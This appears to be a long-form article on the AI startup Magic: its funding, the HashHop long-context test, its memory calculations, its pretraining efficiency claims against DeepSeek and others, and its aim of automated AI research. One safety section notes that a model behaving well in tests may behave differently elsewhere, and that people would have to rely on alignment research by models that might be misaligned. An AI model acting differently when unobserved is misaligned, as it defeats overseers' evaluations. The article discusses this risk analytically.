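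Cognition, the maker of the coding agent Devin, found a middle way that Steinberger's argument leaves out. It trains an open-weight model further. Once Cognition has downloaded the parameters, the supplier can't cut it off or raise the price. *Introducing SWE-2* (September 2026) describes a model that Cognition trained from Moonshot's Kimi K3. The training raised the score on Cognition's own coding benchmark, FrontierCode 1.1 Main, from 44.2% to 50.0%, within a point of Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and at 64% lower cost.

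Its successor came out on 24 November with the same base. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2.1* (2026) gives these scores, among others:

| | SWE-2.1 | Kimi K3.1 | GPT-6.2 Sol | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCode 2.0 | 41.3 | 19.9 | 43.8 | 47.3 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.1 | 50.0 | 59.7 | 61.5 | 65.8 |

SWE-2.1 comes close to the big laboratories' models on the first test, which Cognition designed. It falls behind even Moonshot's newer Kimi K3.1 on the second, so Cognition's extra training doesn't always outweigh a better starting model. Cognition can at least switch starting models. For SWE-2 Flash, a smaller model, it used an American base from Thinking Machines and raised its FrontierCode 2.0 score from 3.2% to 24.0%, according to *Introducing SWE-2 Flash* (2026). But Cognition still depends on other companies continuing to publish good models, and it inherits most of their design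 choices.

Magic chose the harder route, though that route may have become cheaper. In September 2026, Magic reported that it had matched the base version of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading open-weight model, at predicting unfamiliar text, using about a fiftieth of the computation. It put the cost at roughly $0.5 million, which excludes salaries and earlier failed runs. Magic still has no generally available product whose profits its own model could protect.

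## From a coding product to an AGI laboratory, 2024 to 2026

In February 2024, Magic raised $117 million, about four times what it had raised in its first two years. Nat Friedman and his investment partner Daniel Gross led the round and supplied $100 million of it. CapitalG and Elad Gil invested again, and Magic's total reached $145 million. Freethink quotes Gross's commercial case for the deal, in which he asked "how much is a colleague worth?" if a copilot brings in $10 billion of revenue.

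Magic had still given few public demonstrations. According to *Magic AI Raises $117M for Generative AI Coding ‘Coworker’ Not ‘Copilot’*, the company was already training its next models on thousands of chips and described its work on code as a path toward AGI. Steinberger explained the connection more fully to Sequoia Capital later that year.

### Why a programmer might lead to AGI

Building an AI model mostly involves writing software and running experiments. Steinberger reasoned that a good enough AI software engineer could therefore do every job at Magic, including building its models. Few people are excellent AI researchers, but a company can run as many copies of a program as its computers allow. Those copies could build a better model, which would then do the next round of work better.

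He expected the same to apply to alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. He said that if he had Noam Shazeer, a co-inventor of the transformer, on his computer, he could start a million copies and "maybe alignment would just be solved". He admitted he was simplifying a great deal.

Steinberger called the AI software engineer the "MVP of AGI". MVP stands for "minimum viable product", a startup term for the simplest version worth releasing. The engineer would not have to do everything, as long as it could build the system that did. For the same reason, he had no interest in training a video generator like OpenAI's Sora.

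The argument is weaker if a shortage of computing power limits AI research more than a shortage of researchers does. To judge one change to its training method, Magic trains three models, the largest with about 100 times the computation of the smallest. A million copies of Shazeer would have far more ideas to test, but they would all have to share the same chips. They might choose their experiments better than people do, so automation would still help, though by much less than a factor of a million.

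A more serious objection is that the plan might succeed and prove dangerous. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison of company policies by an organisation that evaluates AI models, warns that automated AI research could make capabilities grow faster than people can put oversight and safeguards in place. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) says the main safety measures should be ready by the time AI agents with strong research and engineering skills arrive. Among the capabilities that call for strong safeguards, Magic's own AGI Readiness Policy lists a model that can "effectively replace high-level machine learning researchers", which is very close to what Magic is trying to build.

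Magic replies that automation will speed up safety research too. On its website, which PYMNTS quoted in August 2024, the company said that automating AI research and programming could "solve alignment more reliably than humans can alone". This is a reasonable answer if other laboratories will automate their research anyway, because alignment would fall further behind if only people worked on it.

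But capabilities research is probably easier to automate than alignment research. A program can immediately measure whether a new training method makes a model better at predicting text. Alignment has no equally good measure, since a model that behaves well in tests may behave differently elsewhere. People would also have to rely on alignment research by models that might be misaligned. Steinberger offered to discuss scalable oversight, the study of how people can supervise AI systems more capable than they are, but the conversation moved on. He gave a reason to expect faster alignment research but did not show that it would keep pace with capabilities research.

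The AGI Readiness Policy had appeared by August 2024, when the first edition of METR's comparison mentioned it. It covers cyberattacks, biological weapons, automated AI research and models that can copy themselves and pay for their own upkeep. Once a newly trained model scored above 50% on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, the policy required Magic to add a full system of tests for dangerous capabilities before releasing the model or continuing much further with development. If the tests weren't ready, Magic had to halt development. In September 2026 Magic promised an updated policy. It published no LiveCodeBench score with its new results, so they don't show whether its models have passed the 50% threshold.

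### LTM-2-mini and HashHop

On 29 August 2024, Magic announced LTM-2-mini, a model with a context window of 100 million tokens. The window is 20 times as long as LTM-1's and can hold about 10 million lines of code or 750 novels.

The usual way to test a long context window is to hide an odd sentence in a long text and have the model find it. Magic's example is two people having coffee in the middle of a novel about whales. Because the sentence is out of place, a model can pick it out as it reads and forget almost everything else. Magic designed HashHop to remove this clue by filling the window with pairs of random strings, or hashes. No pair stands out, and the question could be about any of them, so the model has to remember them all.

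The test also makes the model connect facts from different places. Suppose the window contains these pairs, in this order, among millions of others:

- pQx → wBn
- kTf → pQx
- wBn → zLr

Given kTf, the model has to answer pQx, wBn, zLr, which takes three hops. A programmer does something similar when tracing a value through several files. In a harder version, the model has to give the final string without writing down the ones in between.

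Magic tested chains of up to six hops, and its model had this accuracy:

| Context length | Writing out every hop | Jumping two hops at once |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 to 32 million tokens | 100% | 100% |
| 50 million tokens | 95% | 95% |
| 100 million tokens | 85–95% | 80% |

Accuracy fell when the model had to make three or more hops at once. Magic had trained this model on hashes, so the results show that the design can store and find information across an enormous window, but not that it can understand a large program.

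Magic trained a separate prototype on code changes. It was several orders of magnitude smaller than the leading models, and Magic said that it was not yet good enough at programming. Still, it added a password strength meter to Documenso, an open-source project, without help. It also built a calculator using a custom interface framework provided in its context window. The calculator is better evidence for Magic's approach, because the model had to learn the framework from the context instead of remembering it from training.

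### The memory a long window needs

A transformer normally keeps two lists of numbers, a key and a value, for every earlier token in each of its layers, so that it doesn't have to recompute them for each new token. Magic worked out how much memory this takes for Llama 3.1 405B, a large open-weight model from Meta. Llama has 126 layers. Each has 8 sets of keys and values, with 128 numbers in a key and 128 in a value, and each number takes 2 bytes:

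126 × 8 × 128 × 2 × 2 = 516,096 bytes per token

That is about 516 kilobytes per token, so 100 million tokens need about 52 terabytes. An H100, the Nvidia chip many laboratories were using at the time, has 80 gigabytes of memory, so storing one user's context would take about 645 of them. Magic rounds the total down to 51 terabytes and gets 638. It had 8,000 H100s at the time, enough to store the contexts of about 12 users.

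Magic said that its design needed only a small fraction of one H100 per user, and that consulting the context took about a thousandth of the computation Llama needed for each token generated. The difference is large partly because Magic chose such a long context for the comparison. At 100,000 tokens, Llama's keys and values take up 52 gigabytes and fit on one chip.

### The $320 million round

Magic announced in the same post that it had raised $320 million. The new investors included former Google head Eric Schmidt, the trading firm Jane Street, the software company Atlassian, and Sequoia. Friedman, Gross, Gil and CapitalG invested again. The host of Sequoia Capital's podcast later said on the show that the long-context results had led the firm to invest.

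Magic's total funding appears as both $465 million and $515 million. PYMNTS took the lower figure from Magic's post on the day it appeared, and it matches the sum of the announced rounds of $28 million, $117 million and $320 million. An archived copy of the post has $515 million, so the company must have changed the number later. The simplest explanation is that Magic raised another $50 million, though it may have added money it had left out before. Clay's *How Much Did Magic Raise?*, a business-data page, lists one later investment, about $1 million from Flat Capital in January 2025, which is too small to explain the difference.

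Much of the money was for computing power. Magic had 23 employees, but it planned two supercomputers on Google's cloud. According to Google's announcement of the deal, *Magic partners with Google Cloud to train frontier-scale LLMs* (Vahdat, 2024), the second would use Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips and could grow to tens of thousands of them.

### Failed training runs and a new method

Magic said in August 2024 that it was training a large LTM-2 model. It does not mention that model in its September 2026 research update, where it says its first attempts to scale up "kept blowing up in a wide variety of ways". Magic made those attempts after training a small long-context model in late 2024, so the large LTM-2 was probably among the failures.

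Magic went back to finding bugs and making training stable. It worked out how to adjust the training settings as models grow, and how to reduce computation by using less precise arithmetic without making the model worse. Then it looked for ways to get more from each unit of computation. Some changes that helped tiny models did not help large ones, and some standard features of language models turned out to be unnecessary.

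The final method combines tens of changes to the model's design, the training procedure and the data. Small improvements multiply, so 30 changes that each make training 10% more efficient would together make it about 17 times as efficient. Magic estimates that V3, its model of early 2026, was 1.9 times as efficient as V2 from late 2024. V4 was 11 times as efficient as V3 in July, and V5 was 24 times as efficient as V4 by September.

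The progress was therefore very recent. On the same scale, the method behind DeepSeek V4 Pro was 5.6 times as efficient as V2 and much more efficient than V3. Magic had used more computation on V3 than on any V5 model, so nearly four years after the company's founding, its largest training run was still less efficient than DeepSeek's.

### What the fifty-fold saving means

Magic compares base models by how well they predict text they have not seen. If a model gives the correct next token a probability of 1/2, its error is 1 bit, and at 1/8 it is 3 bits. For a probability p, the error is −log<sub>2</sub>(p) bits. Adding up the errors and dividing by the length of the text in bytes gives bits per byte, and lower is better. Dividing by bytes allows a fair comparison between models that split text into tokens differently.

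On private code, V5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro both scored 0.202, which means they typically gave each correct byte, usually one character in code, a probability of about 87%. DeepSeek used about 9.7 × 10<sup>24</sup> arithmetic operations to reach that score, about 60 times the 1.6 × 10<sup>23</sup> or so that this V5 model used. Magic puts the ratio at 48, based on a curve fitted to its own training runs. The V5 run cost about $0.5 million.

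Magic then spent about $4 million training a V5 model with ten times as much computation. The model beat every open-weight base model in the comparison. Magic estimates that reaching this level with DeepSeek's method would cost more than $100 million.

The extra computation lowered the score on private code only from 0.202 to 0.194. Because the curve is so flat, small measurement errors change the multiple a lot. If DeepSeek's true score were 0.198, Magic's advantage would shrink to about a third of the reported figure. Magic did have Fireworks, a company that runs AI models for customers, confirm the rivals' scores.

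The saving also depends on the text and on the rival. These are Magic's estimates of how many times more computation each rival used for the same result:

| Test text | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Kimi K2 | Nemotron 3 Ultra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private code | 48 | 31 | 47 |
| Research papers, all subjects | 45 | 41 | 35 |
| Computer science papers | 120 | 108 | 69 |
| Engineering papers | 48 | 49 | 38 |
| Physics papers | 29 | 29 | 24 |
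| Mathematics papers | 21 | 16 | 22 |
| Worked solutions to maths problems | 127 | 58 | 15 |

Some of the variation probably comes from specialisation. Magic wants a model for programming and AI research, and it deliberately gives less priority to subjects such as local news, sport and famous people. A company that concentrates its training on computer science will look efficient at predicting computer science, even with an ordinary method. The lower figures for physics and mathematics papers, which are still above 15, may better show how much the method contributes.

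The worked solutions are harder to interpret because Magic generated them with Kimi K3, so the test partly measures how familiar a model is with Kimi K3's writing style. This may be why the multiple ranges from 15 to 127.

Magic also tested its models on solving problems rather than predicting text. It gave them a short course of reinforcement learning, then 400 private competition problems in mathematics. The $4 million model solved 72%, ahead of the finished DeepSeek V4 Pro at 65% but behind Claude 5.1 at 98% and GPT-6 Astra at 100%. The $0.5 million model, which had matched DeepSeek's base model on private code, solved only 31%. Magic thinks its rivals used far more reinforcement learning, so its models could improve with more of it. But the fifty-fold saving applies to pretraining, and Magic has not shown a similar saving for a finished model.

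DeepSeek V4 was not at the frontier either. It was about three to six months behind the leading models when it came out in April, according to Willison (2026). OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish their base models, so Magic could not test whether its pretraining was more efficient than theirs.

Magic's next step is reinforcement learning on long tasks. When a task takes hundreds of steps, the model first has to find an approach that works, and the training method then has to assign the reward to the steps that led to success. Magic also wants agents to keep learning after release by storing what they learn in their long context windows. It is working on alignment training as well. It gave no release date.

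### Whether Magic changed its aim

Magic's public statements make the company look as if it had pivoted from programming tools to AGI:

| Date | On programming | On AGI |
|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | An AI colleague for software engineers | A closing line about "aligned, superhuman AGI" |
| 2023, in a podcast | A code completion product that brings early feedback | "We're building towards AGI and safe AGI in particular" |
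| August 2024 | Long-context models for software development | Automating AI research is the best path to safe AGI |
| September 2026 | The best model for coding and AI research | An invitation to help build "aligned superintelligence" |

Steinberger told Sequoia Capital in 2024, while he was raising money to build AGI, that it had always been his aim. But his statements from 2023 don't depend on his later memory of his aims. In the podcast, which Freethink quotes, he already treated code completion as a way to learn from users and said that Magic was "thinking a lot further".

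The emphasis also depended on who was speaking. In Google's August 2024 announcement, Vahdat described Magic's mission as developing code assistants, while Steinberger said that "Magic's goal is to build AGI".

Magic kept its aim, but the purpose of its programming product changed. In 2023, Steinberger promoted the product as a remedy for the shortage of engineers, and customers were expected to help improve it. By 2024, he was also presenting it as a way to automate Magic's own research, and customers would have to wait because he was reluctant to launch early.

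"Pivot" better describes the change in Magic's technical work. Until 2024, Magic's main selling point was the length of its context window. After the failed training runs, the company had to learn to pretrain large models reliably and cheaply, and its main results in 2026 were about pretraining.
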